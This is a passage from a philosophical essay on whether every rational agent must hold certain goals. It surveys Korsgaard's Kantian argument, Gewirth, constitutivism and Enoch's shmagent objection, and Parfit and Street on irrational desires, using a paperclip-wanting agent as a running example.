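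Langton tests this answer with the case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who studied Kant's work and wrote to him in 1791 after an unhappy love affair. In a later letter, she told him she felt a vast emptiness inside and around her, and that nothing attracted her. She took her own life in 1803. If people matter only because they value themselves, Langton argues, then Maria was right to think she didn't matter. Langton finds this conclusion unacceptable and believes Kant would have too. On her reading, Kant thought Maria's worth didn't depend on anybody's attitude, including her own.

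Korsgaard could reply that Maria did value some things. She wrote letters and wanted an answer, so by step 1 she treated getting an answer as good, and by step 4 she was committed to her own value whether or not she felt it. But this reply relies on step 4, the step in dispute. Korsgaard herself says it is hard to claim that people who kill themselves because they feel worthless have done wrong, since they have violated no value they still believe in.

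The two answers to Langton's question also have different consequences for an agent that doesn't value humanity. If humanity has value only because agents confer it, an agent that confers none hasn't overlooked anything. If humanity is valuable whatever anyone thinks, the agent has overlooked something, but we would need a reason other than the argument from choosing to believe that humanity has this value.

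Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, describes a similar objection by Paul Guyer. Guyer thinks that if we ask why we should care what a rational agent must be committed to, Korsgaard must eventually answer that being rational is objectively valuable, and so assume what she was trying to prove. Erkan believes a modified version of her view can avoid this. It would have to show that an agent makes a mistake by not valuing its own rationality, without first assuming that rationality is valuable.

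### From my humanity to yours

Even if step 4 is correct and each of us must value our own capacity to choose, step 5 doesn't obviously follow. A father can love his daughter, know that other children are just like her, and not love them, without being inconsistent.

A Kantian will say that the cases are different. The father loves his daughter partly because she is his, whereas I am supposed to value my humanity because of what it does, and your humanity does the same thing. But if my choosing to collect stamps makes them worth collecting only for me, then your choosing to collect coins makes them worth collecting only for you. I can accept that your humanity does for you what mine does for me, and still not care about your coins or about you. Step 5 follows only if my choice makes stamps good from everyone's point of view. Step 1 doesn't establish this, since I can pursue my ends without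 expecting anyone else to care about them.

Korsgaard has replied that reasons are essentially public, like the meanings of words. She imagines someone tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor can't hear this as mere noise. He understands that he would object, and would think his objection gave his own tormentor a reason to stop. Korsgaard thinks he must then acknowledge that the stranger's objection gives him a reason to stop too.

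Her example shows that we can't help understanding other people's reasons, but we can understand a reason without sharing it. A poker player knows exactly why her opponent wants her to fold, and this gives her no reason to fold. The tormentor might also admit that he would object to being tormented, while denying that his objection would give anyone else a reason to stop. That would make him callous, and most people would find it hard to think about themselves this way, but it isn't clear that he would be contradicting himself.

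### Promoting humanity and respecting it

Even if every step succeeded, an agent might be able to accept the conclusion without acquiring a new goal to work towards. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan distinguishes values we promote from values we respect. Someone who wants peace may support disarmament to bring it about, whereas someone who respects a housemate's privacy knocks before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy consists of in that situation. It isn't a means to some further result, and he isn't trying to produce as much respect for privacy as he can.

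Kant's conclusion is mostly of the second kind. His principle forbids a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, because the surgeon would be using the patient merely as a means. If humanity were something to promote, the surgeon might have to do it, since that would leave more rational beings alive. The principle also doesn't require anyone to create as many rational beings as possible. So it mainly limits how we may pursue whatever goals we have. Agent 2 from the previous section could respect that limit and still want only paperclips, provided it never deceived or coerced anyone to get them.

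Kant also argues in the *Groundwork* that a person who really treats others as ends will try, as far as he can, to further their ends. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. An agent that had to adopt these for their own sake would have terminal goals it didn't choose, which would rule out a wholehearted devotion to paperclips.

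But these goals leave a lot open. Kant allows us much freedom to decide whom to help and how much, and he doesn't think we must maximise other people's happiness. One person could fulfil the duty by teaching children to read and another by visiting the sick. Both could spend much of their lives on things unrelated to anyone's happiness. The duty to help others also depends on step 5, since an agent committed only to its own humanity would have no reason to adopt other people's ends.

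### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach a similar conclusion without claiming that choosing makes things good. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he begins with something that any agent must accept about itself, which is that it acts for a purpose. He then asks what else the agent must accept to avoid contradicting itself. His argument has roughly six steps:

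1. I do X for purpose E.
2. So I regard E as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth acting for.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve E or almost any other purpose. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being, which means holding that other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
5. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
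6. So I must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean control over one's own behaviour, and "well-being" to mean the conditions and abilities one needs to act successfully, such as life, health and some peace of mind. He concludes that we must act in accordance with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as our own, which he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency. He thinks anyone who rejects this principle contradicts something they accepted by acting at all.

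Most critics reject step 4. Gewirth defends it by supposing that I deny having the right. Then I must accept that other people may take away my freedom and well-being, so I must accept that I may be left without them. But according to step 3, I must have them. Gewirth thinks I can't accept both.

The difficulty is that "must" and "may" don't seem to conflict here. A goalkeeper facing a last-minute penalty can believe without contradiction that she must save it if her team is to win and that the striker may score, because the first is about what she needs and the second is about what the rules allow. An agent could likewise believe that it needs its freedom, and intend to defend it, without believing that anyone does wrong by taking it away.

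Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related objection in *After Virtue* (1981). He argues that needing something is different from having a right to it, and that rights exist only where a society has rules that establish them. He compares claiming a right without such rules to presenting a cheque in a society without money.

Bernard Williams questions whether the agent has to make any claim about what others may do. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he agrees that an agent will want other people not to interfere with its freedom. But Gewirth assumes that an agent that doesn't prohibit interference must permit it. Williams points out that the agent may not be making rules for other people, in which case it does neither.

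### Beyleveld's defence

Deryck Beyleveld answered these and many other objections in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). He thinks critics often misunderstand whose standards are involved in step 4. Gewirth is asking what I must think from my own point of view as an agent. He isn't claiming that other people must recognise my right, or even that I have it. From my point of view, I must oppose anything that would stop me from acting for my purposes. If I judged other people's interference acceptable, I would be accepting the loss of something I have just said I can't do without. So by my own standards, they ought not to interfere.

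Read this way, step 4 is much more plausible, but step 6 is harder to derive from it. The goalkeeper judges, from her own point of view, that the ball should stay out of the net. If her reason is that her team needs to win, consistency requires her to admit that the striker has the same kind of reason for thinking the ball should go in, but it doesn't require her to let him score. Similarly, if I judge by my own standards that you ought not to interfere with me, I must accept that you can judge by yours that I ought not to interfere with you, but I haven't yet accepted your judgement.

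Beyleveld disagrees because of step 5. He thinks my claim rests on my being an agent, not on anything special about me. If I said I had the right only because I was clever, I would have to admit that I would lack it if I weren't clever. But I would still need my freedom then, so I would still have to claim the right. Being an agent must therefore be enough to have the right, so I must accept that you have it too, since you are also an agent.

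This is a good reason not to base the claim on cleverness, but it doesn't show that the claim must rest on agency in general. My objection to interference might be that it would stop me from achieving my purposes, which is true however clever I am. Generalising from that shows only that each agent has grounds to object to interference with itself. To get any further, the right in step 4 would have to give other people reasons as well, and MacIntyre and Williams think I don't have to claim that kind of right. So Gewirth seems to need a weak right for step 4 to be plausible and a stronger one for step 6 to follow.

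Gewirth's principle, like Kant's, would mostly limit how agents pursue their goals. A theorem-prover could comply by not stealing computers or imprisoning rival mathematicians. Gewirth also thinks we must help people in serious danger when we can do so without comparable loss to ourselves, so the theorem-prover would sometimes have to stop working to save someone from drowning. But it wouldn't have to look for people to rescue, and it could return to its proofs afterwards.

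Steps 1 to 3, the part of the argument that critics are least inclined to dispute, give nearly every agent something to want. A surgeon, a stamp collector and a theorem-prover all need to be alive and able to act. But step 3 makes freedom and well-being necessary because agents need them for their other purposes, so it supports wanting them only as means. A woman willing to die to save her children needs her freedom and strength until they are safe. After that, Gewirth's first three steps don't imply that she must want freedom and strength for their own sake.

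## Is there a goal that an agent must have in order to act at all?

Gewirth tried to show what an agent must accept because it acts. Constitutivists make a related claim about what an agent must aim at. They think the norms that bind an agent come from what it is to be an agent, and they usually explain this by comparing action to chess.

A beginner who leaves her queen undefended is playing chess badly, but the pattern-maker described earlier isn't playing chess at all, because he doesn't care about checkmate. *Agency as Normative Kind* holds that someone who faces a much weaker opponent only to practise an opening or to crush the opponent's self-esteem isn't playing either. That may be too strict, since a father who lets his daughter win is surely playing chess with her in some sense. But people who play in earnest are trying to checkmate each other, and this aim gives us a standard for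 judging their moves.

Constitutivists think that intentional action also has a constitutive aim. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with the first two steps based on definitions by the philosopher Paul Katsafanas:

1. Every action aims at a certain goal, G, and aiming at G is part of what makes it an action.
2. If something aims at a goal, then achieving that goal is a standard of success for it.
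3. So G is a standard of success for every action.
4. Nothing can be an agent without acting.
5. So every agent has a reason to pursue G, whatever else it wants.

Step 1 is surprising, because making porridge and walking in the park don't seem to have a goal in common. Step 5 is also a stronger claim than the steps before it. A burglary that ends in arrest fails by the standards of burglary, but those standards don't give anyone a reason to burgle. Constitutivists think the standards of action do give us reasons, often because they think we can't give up acting.

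### Four accounts of what action aims at

Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that to act at all, an agent must aim to make itself into a single agent. Suppose a man wants to go for a run and also wants to stay in bed. If the stronger desire simply moves him, Korsgaard thinks something has happened in him but he hasn't acted. Getting up is his action only if it comes from him as a whole, and he achieves this by using a principle to decide which desire to follow. The principle has to be general, because if he willed each thing for that occasion only, he would be nothing more than a series of impulses.

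Korsgaard argues that only principles that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative can fully unify a person. This seems to imply that wrongdoers don't act, which would make it hard to blame them. She replies that a defective action is still an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. Wrongdoers, like the builder of that house, do badly what everyone engaged in the same activity is trying to do.

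David Velleman thinks that action aims at self-understanding. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he imagines that you are walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly can't remember why, and stop until you do. He takes this as evidence of a standing desire to know what we are doing, which we rarely notice because it is usually satisfied. The desire also affects what we choose, since we tend to do what would make sense to us. A woman who thinks of herself as a loyal friend can easily make sense of visiting a friend in hospital, but would find it harder to make sense of staying at home.

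As Clark describes it, Velleman tries to explain first how practical reason can be objective, and then how it supports morality. The support is fairly weak. People who have to make sense to each other as well as to themselves may find this easier if they share some moral practices, but Velleman doesn't claim that only a moral life is intelligible.

Katsafanas proposes two aims in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), both drawn from Nietzsche. One is agential activity, or being in control of what one does. An agent achieves it if he approves of his action and would still approve if he knew more about the motives behind it. A manager may criticise a colleague's report out of envy while believing he is doing it to help her. If he would be ashamed to learn his real motive, he isn't fully in control.

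The other aim is will to power, by which Katsafanas means encountering resistance and overcoming it. He bases this on a theory that human drives seek activities and not just results. People who love crosswords, for example, don't want someone to hand them a finished one. If all human action comes from drives like this, he argues, then all of it aims partly at encountering and overcoming resistance.

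Michael Smith compares agents to things with functions, such as toasters. Just as a good toaster makes good toast, he thinks a good agent is good at finding out about the world and satisfying its desires. In *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015), he argues that an ideal agent would also need certain desires. Suppose a man badly wants to believe that his late father was honest. He could satisfy this desire by ignoring evidence, but he would then be worse at finding out about the world. Smith thinks an ideal agent would avoid such conflicts between its functions by strongly desiring not to interfere with its own thinking.

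An ideal agent also depends on its past and future selves. Someone working through a long proof relies on having done the earlier lines properly and on still being able to think when she reaches the later ones. So an ideal agent would want to help its future self keep the abilities it needs, and not to interfere with their use. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for the agent to care about this only in its own case, and concludes that it would also want to help other agents and not to interfere with them.

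On Smith's view, an agent that doesn't want to help anyone is still an agent, though not an ideal one, just as a toaster that burns the toast is still a toaster. So even if Smith is right, an agent can act without these two goals. Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas, by contrast, think the aims they propose are present whenever anyone acts.

### The shmagent's question

In 2006 David Enoch raised an objection to all theories of this kind. He grants for the sake of argument that action has a constitutive aim, and even that all of morality follows from it. He then imagines someone who lacks the aim. When constitutivists tell this person that he isn't an agent, he asks why he should be one. He says he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim, and who performs "shmactions", which are like actions in every other way.

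People who don't care about chess can say the same about chess. Even someone playing a game may have no reason to make a good move. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) gives the example of a player whose best move is to advance her rook, but who is in a building that is about to collapse. She should leave instead of making the move. Whether the aim of chess matters to her depends on whether she has a reason to play, and she can't find that out from the rules.

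Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. If action aims at self-understanding, for example, constitutivists have shown only that *if* you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to understand yourself. They still need to show that you have a reason to be an agent. If that reason comes from the aim of agency, it won't interest the shmagent, who doesn't have that aim. If it comes from somewhere else, then agency isn't the source of all norms, though constitutivists had hoped it was.

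Enoch objects to step 5, not to step 1. Every agent might still have the same goal, just as every chess player has the goal of checkmate. Enoch denies only that this would give the goal any authority.

### Is there anywhere for the shmagent to stand?

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that nobody can step outside agency the way a player can quit a game of chess. A woman who leaves the chessboard to make tea is still acting, as is one who sits and considers whether chess is worth her time. Asking whether to be an agent means asking for reasons for and against doing something, which is what agents do. So a shmagent who argues with constitutivists must already be an agent. Something that really lacked the aim might make the same sounds, but Ferrero thinks this would challenge constitutivism no more than a trained parrot reciting them would.

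Ferrero argues that people can't put their agency aside while they consider whether to put it aside. A patient who chooses a general anaesthetic won't be an agent for the next hour, but she makes that choice by weighing up reasons, and she has to stay an agent for long enough to carry it out.

Enoch also suggested that people who can't leave the game of agency might play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aim as their own. Ferrero compares this to a prisoner whose captors force him at gunpoint to sit at a chessboard. The prisoner can make legal moves without caring about winning, but then he is only pretending to play. Nobody can pretend to be an agent like this, because pretending is itself an intentional action. Ferrero accepts that people are often reluctant to do what rationality requires, but he thinks this shows only that agency can be hard work.

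In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) replies that none of this matters. He thinks "you inescapably do it" supports "you should do it" no better than "you actually do it" does. He intended the shmagent to represent a doubt that any of us might have about why agency matters, not a real person whom constitutivists could accuse of contradicting himself. That doubt remains even if everyone who expresses it is an agent.

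Hille Paakkunainen defends constitutivism, but she gives an example that supports Enoch on this point. Suppose someone invents a game of stealing food from children, with standards for playing it well, and then finds that he can't stop. Being unable to stop doesn't give him a reason to steal the food.

A constitutivist might answer that Enoch has overlooked the difference between doing something and aiming at it. We can fail to achieve even an inescapable aim, so it makes sense to say that we should try to achieve it. But the food thief can also fail to achieve his aim, and it would be better if he did fail. Because an agent can fail, there can be a standard for success, but this doesn't show that anyone has a reason to meet it.

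Ferrero later clarified that inescapability isn't supposed to create norms. *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) accepts this defence. On this reading, Ferrero has shown only that agents can't ask Enoch's question from outside agency, and something else must explain why the aim of agency has authority. Ferrero had already conceded in 2009 that his argument doesn't guarantee that we have a reason to be agents.

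### Does an agent need a reason to be one?

Silverstein defends constitutivism without claiming that agency is inescapable. We escape it every night by falling asleep. We can leave agency intentionally only by acting, but that doesn't make it inescapable. He can likewise leave his office only by doing something in it, such as walking to the door, and the office is still easy to leave.

He thinks Enoch's question seems troubling because it is ambiguous. It could come from an agent who is considering whether to remain one, as people do whenever they wonder whether to take a nap or have a third martini. If agency has a constitutive aim, that aim determines the answer, which may well be to stop being an agent for a while. If action aimed at pleasure, for example, that aim could itself give an agent reason to stop acting for a bit, because people who try too hard to enjoy themselves often fail.

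If the question instead comes from something that isn't an agent, Silverstein thinks it makes no sense, because reasons for action exist only for beings that can act on them. A sleeper, for example, can't wake up for a reason. We could invent the word "raction" for whatever rocks do, but it wouldn't follow that rocks have reasons for raction. On Silverstein's view, talk of reasons for shmaction has the same problem unless Enoch can explain how a shmagent could reason its way to a shmaction.

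So he concludes that constitutivists don't need to find a reason to be an agent. They claim that a reason for action just is a consideration that bears in the right way on action's constitutive aim. If that is correct, the shmagent's request for a further reason to have that aim has no answer, because there is no such reason.

Paakkunainen argues that the same conclusion holds even if the shmagent's question makes sense. We can explain why a ball is spherical by how its particles are arranged, and the particles don't have to be spherical. Similarly, the nature of agency might explain why agents have reasons without there being a prior reason to be an agent. Reasons may be an exception to this pattern, but Enoch would need to show why.

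These replies are convincing but limited. Enoch's question doesn't refute constitutivism, because a theory of where reasons come from has to begin with something that isn't a reason. But the theory must still explain reasons well. The food-stealing game shows that the aim of an activity doesn't always give people reasons, so constitutivists must say what is special about the aim of action. Paakkunainen accepts this and thinks they had to explain it anyway.

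One possible explanation is that any aim gives an agent some reason to pursue it. Katsafanas accepts something like this. The constitutive aim would then be special only because every agent has it. But agent 2, which wanted paperclips, would also have a reason to make them, and that reason might be much stronger. A constitutivist could reply that paperclips should give way because agent 2 can stop wanting them but can't abandon the aim of action. That seems wrong, because if a smoker can't get rid of his desire for cigarettes, it doesn't follow that he should give up his desire for a long life.

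Other philosophers have tried to answer the shmagent directly. Leffler mentions Caroline Arruda's suggestion that we should be full agents because this lets us pursue other things we value. A person who wants to bring up a child or finish a novel has a reason to remain an agent until she has done it. But agency is then valuable to her as a means, and her reason depends on goals she might not have had.

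### Minimal agents and Martians

Ferrero's defence relies on a very general idea of agency, as the ability to respond to reasons, ask for them and give them. He deliberately takes no position on whether Korsgaard or Velleman is right about its aim. Evan Tiffany thinks constitutivism goes wrong here, by using "agency" in two senses. In *Why Be an Agent?* (2012), he accepts that nobody can argue her way out of agency in the minimal sense, which requires little more than acting for reasons. But he thinks the agency that is supposed to produce moral norms involves much more, such as a commitment to the categorical imperative, so constitutivists can't draw conclusions about it by showing that minimal agency is inescapable.

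Leffler thinks Tiffany has assumed what he needs to prove. Korsgaard believes that anyone who acts for a reason is already committed to the categorical imperative, so she rejects the idea of a minimal kind of agency to which some people add that commitment. Tiffany can't simply reply that minimal agents exist.

It is fair to ask Tiffany for an argument, but Korsgaard needs one too. If a woman compares two job offers and takes the one with the shorter commute, she seems to have acted for a reason, and it isn't obvious that the categorical imperative played a part. Leffler himself later describes beings whose case supports a similar point more strongly.

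He calls them sophisticated shmagents. His Martians are intelligent and knowledgeable, and their behaviour comes entirely from their beliefs and desires, roughly as Hume thought ours does. The categorical imperative plays no part in their psychology. His Saturnians have no separate beliefs and desires, only states that both represent the world and move them to respond to it. A Martian deciding whether to move house notices facts that count for and against moving, weighs them, reaches a conclusion, and can explain why it moved if asked.

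On Korsgaard's theory, the Martian has no reasons because it isn't an agent, yet it certainly seems to have them. It also seems able to ask whether to become an agent, and the answer would matter to it because becoming one would subject it to different norms. Silverstein's comparison with rocks doesn't help, because the Martian reasons its way to what it does. Calling its reasons "shmeasons" doesn't help either, because they would do everything that reasons do. Leffler concludes that constitutivism can't explain all the reasons there are, which makes it a doubtful explanation even of ours.

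A constitutivist could refuse to call the Martians shmagents. Ferrero distinguishes the concept of agency from particular theories, or conceptions, of what it involves. On this view, someone who deliberates and chooses but doesn't aim at self-constitution would still be an agent, so Korsgaard's theory would be wrong. Some other constitutivist theory might be right.

Neither description of the Martians helps to show that a rational being must have a particular goal. If they are agents, then self-constitution isn't the aim of all agents. If they aren't, then a being can plan, deliberate and get what it wants without being an agent in Korsgaard's sense, which is narrower than what most people mean when they ask what a rational agent must want. Philosophers such as Douglas Lavin think there may be several kinds of agents, each with different norms. If they are right, the norms for one kind wouldn't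 bind the others.

### How much could every agent aim at?

Constitutivists could avoid examples like the Martians by choosing an aim so modest that anything capable of acting would have it, but a modest aim also rules out less. Each of the four proposals has a thin version, which probably applies to every agent, and a thick version, which would require much more.

| | Thin version | Thick version |
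|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Following some principle, and not just each impulse as it comes | Following only principles that satisfy the categorical imperative |
| Velleman | Having some idea of what one is doing | Doing whatever makes the most sense to oneself |
| Katsafanas | Trying to overcome obstacles to whatever one is doing | Looking for obstacles in order to overcome them |
| Smith | Having some ability to form true beliefs and satisfy desires | Wanting to help other agents and not interfere with them |

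Agent 2 satisfies all the thin versions. It follows the principle that more paperclips are better, it knows that it is making them, it deals with obstacles, and it is good at getting what it wants. None of this gives it a reason to want anything else. Most of the thick versions would require more of agent 2, but it is doubtful whether every agent must accept them.

G. A. Cohen objected to Korsgaard's earlier work with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He keeps his word to his associates even when it would be easier not to, so he isn't just following his impulses. Korsgaard replied that his code does create obligations for him, but that he would see a deeper obligation to give up this way of life if he reflected for long enough. That second claim depends on her argument that reasons are public, so that he can't value his own humanity without valuing everyone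 else's. If that argument fails, a wicked principle can unify a person as well as a good one can.

Velleman's thick version hardly counts against agent 2. An agent that spends all its time making paperclips because it wants paperclips would probably understand itself better than most of us do. Also, some people don't choose what makes the most sense to them. A cautious accountant might sell his house and join a circus, and be as puzzled by this as his friends are. He knows what he is doing, so he is acting, but he could have done something much easier to understand.

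Agential activity has a similar limitation. A torturer might approve of what he does and still approve after learning everything about his motives. Will to power has more distinctive consequences, since it would give people a reason to prefer difficult activities to easy ones. But someone who takes an aspirin for a headache doesn't want the headache to be hard to cure. Katsafanas could say that taking the aspirin is a small part of some larger activity in which she does want a challenge. Perhaps human lives usually contain such activities, but he infers this from a theory of human drives. Agent 2 might have no such drives, and would be delighted to get paperclips without any effort.

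Smith's argument has two weak points. First, the man who wants to think well of his father has a conflict between knowing the truth and satisfying his desire. He could resolve it either by acquiring a desire not to interfere with his own thinking or by ceasing to care what his father was like. As with John's desserts, the conflict doesn't determine which change to make. Second, the step from oneself to others needs more support. I rely on my future self to finish my proof, but I don't rely on most strangers for anything similar, and Smith has to show that this difference is irrelevant. Kant's argument for humanity had the same difficulty in getting from my own case to yours.

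On theories like Smith's, we ought to be ideal agents even though we often aren't. Leffler also objects that these theories don't fully determine the norms they are supposed to explain. It is certainly unclear how to choose between accounts of an agent's function. If the function is only to satisfy desires, agent 2 may already be close to ideal.

It is also unclear whether a thin aim is a terminal goal. Nearly everyone who acts has some idea of what they are doing, but it doesn't follow that they act in order to have that idea. A woman who telephones her mother because she loves her isn't doing it to understand herself. Velleman can reply that the desire for self-understanding operates in the background and affects how she pursues her other goals. In that case, the desire is more like grammar, which affects how people speak but is hardly ever their reason for speaking. Velleman does describe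 it as a desire, and self-understanding might be a terminal goal for people who would miss it if they lost it. But an agent could know what it is doing without wanting that knowledge for its own sake.

### Is constitutivism a form of Aristotelianism?

*Agency as Normative Kind* claims that constitutivism is a form of Aristotelianism because both theories hold that what a thing is determines what it is for that thing to do well. Aristotle thought that the function of a human being is rational activity, and that we flourish by doing it well. Constitutivists say that action has an aim, and that we succeed as agents by achieving it.

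Katsafanas had tried to separate the two theories. He asked why anyone should care about being a defective instance of her kind, much as McDowell's rational wolf asks why it should hunt with the pack, and he thought Aristotelians couldn't answer. *Agency as Normative Kind* points out that this resembles the shmagent's question, and proposes that Aristotelians give the constitutivist's answer. People can't help caring, because everything they do aims at flourishing. The paper then offers this argument:

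1. All agents aim to flourish.
2. The virtues are the excellences that one needs in order to flourish.
3. So all agents aim to cultivate virtue.

The two theories have a similar structure, and an Aristotelian can borrow the constitutivist's answer, but it is misleading to say that one reduces to the other. Foot's norms depend on how the members of a species live, while Korsgaard's are supposed to bind anything that acts, so the two theories would imply different things about what a rational lion should do.

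The argument also doesn't work as it stands, because people can aim at something without aiming at what it requires. A man who wants to be healthy may need to eat less salt, but if he has never heard that salt is bad for him, he isn't aiming to eat less of it. At most, the first two premises show that all agents need the virtues to get what they want.

Whether they show even that depends on what "flourish" means. If it means living in whatever way one thinks best, perhaps every human aims to flourish, but Cohen's Mafioso may be flourishing already. If it means living justly and kindly, the second premise is easy to accept, but the Mafioso is a counterexample to the first, because he acts without aiming to live that way.

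## If some goals are objectively good, must a rational agent pursue them?

Constitutivists look for a compelled goal in the nature of agency, while realists about value look at the things an agent might want. If relieving pain is worth doing regardless of what anyone thinks, then an agent that doesn't care about pain is missing something, much as a person who thinks the Earth is flat is. Realists don't have to show that this agent contradicts itself, but they do have to show that a want can be mistaken even when it involves no false belief, which Hume denied.

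### Parfit on irrational desires

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, answers Hume that we have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A desire can therefore be irrational without being false, if it gives the person no reason to act on it. (He uses "irrational" broadly, to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.)

Parfit points out that our reason for doing something is seldom just that we want to do it. We read a book because it is witty, or help a stranger because the stranger needs help. Facts like these make a thing worth wanting. So he thinks it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational to want something worth avoiding. He imagines a person who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time, knowing that he won't enjoy it, feel less guilty or benefit in any other way.

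This standard is more permissive than it sounds. Parfit thinks that likes and dislikes such as loving cold showers or hating the sound of squeaking chalk can't be irrational. He also takes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who would like there to be parsley on the moon, and calls this desire an excellent whim. Since the standard allows that desire, it isn't obvious that it would rule out agent 2's desire for paperclips.

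Parfit finds the clearest cases of irrationality in attitudes to pain that draw an arbitrary line. The best known is that of a man with future Tuesday indifference, who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He minds pain as much as anyone when a Tuesday comes, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit thinks that the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains, and that preferring it for no reason is irrational.

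Nobody is like this, so Parfit compares the man with people who are slightly more familiar. Most of us care less about pain that is further off. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to the victims of a fire less than a mile from his home, but nothing to victims a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thinks both are irrational. Yet he says that a man with no concern for others at all, though deplorable, may not be irrational. That man draws no arbitrary line, and Parfit leaves open whether reason requires him to care about others.

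A follower of Hume might say that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such attitudes. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the follower of Hume has conceded his point, because we would have to decide which desires are irrational before we could define "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction, it is hard to know whether it is true. And a complete theory of rationality ought to explain what would be wrong with the Tuesday man if such a person existed.

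### Is the Tuesday man mistaken or just strange?

Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) replied that the man looks much less irrational once we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, describes the two ways she fills in his story.

In Parfit's version, the man's attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he happily books the operation, and on Tuesday he is desperate to cancel it. Street thinks that his earlier and later selves are in effect trying to defeat each other's plans. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week. This may be irrational, but a Humean could agree that it is, because the problem is the conflict between his attitudes, not what any one of them is about.

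Street therefore describes another man, Indy, whose attitude is the same all week. Because of an odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. He books the operation for Tuesday, stays calm while the surgeon cuts, and is glad afterwards that he did. Indy is very unlike us, but it is hard to say what he has got wrong. If Street is right that part of being in pain is wanting it to stop, Indy may not even be in pain.

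*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy doesn't really care about Tuesdays. If his captors locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His preference follows a change in how pain feels, and anyone might prefer to have an operation when it won't distress him. To test for real indifference to Tuesdays, the post offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

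1. On Tuesday, the machine makes him suffer intensely. It also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself.
2. On Wednesday, the machine makes him suffer moderately.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

The test shows that Indy's calm can't be used to defend the attitude Parfit had in mind. But Street could defend a man who chooses Tuesday for a painful session. He would scream through it, thinking it was Wednesday, and then shrug when he learned the date. Whenever he knew what day it was, he would stand by his choice. Most people would agree with Parfit that this man is irrational. Street could say that he is stranger than Indy but no more mistaken, and that we are so sure he is wrong because pain matters to us every day of the week. More detail about the man wouldn't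 settle the dispute, because the two sides already agree on everything about him except whether he is making a mistake.

### Does everyone have a reason to avoid agony?

Parfit made a more general argument in *On What Matters* (2011) against subjectivism, which he takes to be the view that all of a person's reasons depend on their present desires, or on those they would have now if they knew the facts and deliberated well. Edward (2022) gives a short version in *St. Petersburg covers, the agony argument, and Notes from Underground*, using the example of someone who doesn't care about future agony.

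1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism entails that he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

One objection is that everyone does want to avoid future agony. Parfit replied that many people who believed in Hell tried to stop sinning only when they fell ill and Hell seemed near.

Subjectivists had long faced the objection that everyone has reasons to be moral, and many were willing to answer that some people don't. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, points out that it is much harder to say that some people have no reason to avoid agony. He accepts the first premise but rejects the second, partly because of what Parfit says about pain. Parfit thinks that having a sensation one dislikes is bad, but that no sensation is bad in itself and nobody has a reason to like or dislike one. So the reason to avoid agony seems to come from the sufferer's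 own attitude, as subjectivists say all reasons do.

Parfit answers that disliking a sensation isn't a kind of desire, because we can want to avoid next year's pain but can only dislike what we are feeling now. Sobel replies that this distinguishes a dislike from the desire not to have sensations one dislikes, but that the dislike could still be another kind of desire. A subjectivist could trust such a desire more than most, since nobody is better placed to know what a sensation is like than the person having it.

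Parfit puts more weight on timing. Someone who doesn't care about next year's agony may have no desire now that avoiding it would satisfy, even after thinking carefully. Sobel thinks Parfit defines subjectivism so narrowly that his argument, even if it worked, would refute fewer theories than one might expect. Someone could hold, for instance, that an agent's reasons depend on its future attitudes as well as its present ones. On that theory, a man who will hate the agony next year has a reason now to prevent it.

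Edward suggests another reply, from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. Its narrator says that people are rebels by nature, so if there were objective reasons, following them would be agony. This doesn't much weaken Parfit's view, because he could count that agony as a reason to do something else.

The first premise is about as hard to deny as any claim in this debate, and Sobel's reply does not refute it. But it applies only to agents that can suffer. An agent that never disliked any of its own states would have no agony to avoid. The premise also covers only a person's own agony, so someone could accept it while caring nothing about other people's.

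### The coherent Caligula

Street imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, who wants above all to make people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and nothing else he values counts against torture.

Street is a Humean constructivist. On her view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), an agent's reasons depend on what that agent already happens to value, so this Caligula has reasons to torture people for fun. Street takes him to show that a person can reason perfectly well without valuing humanity.

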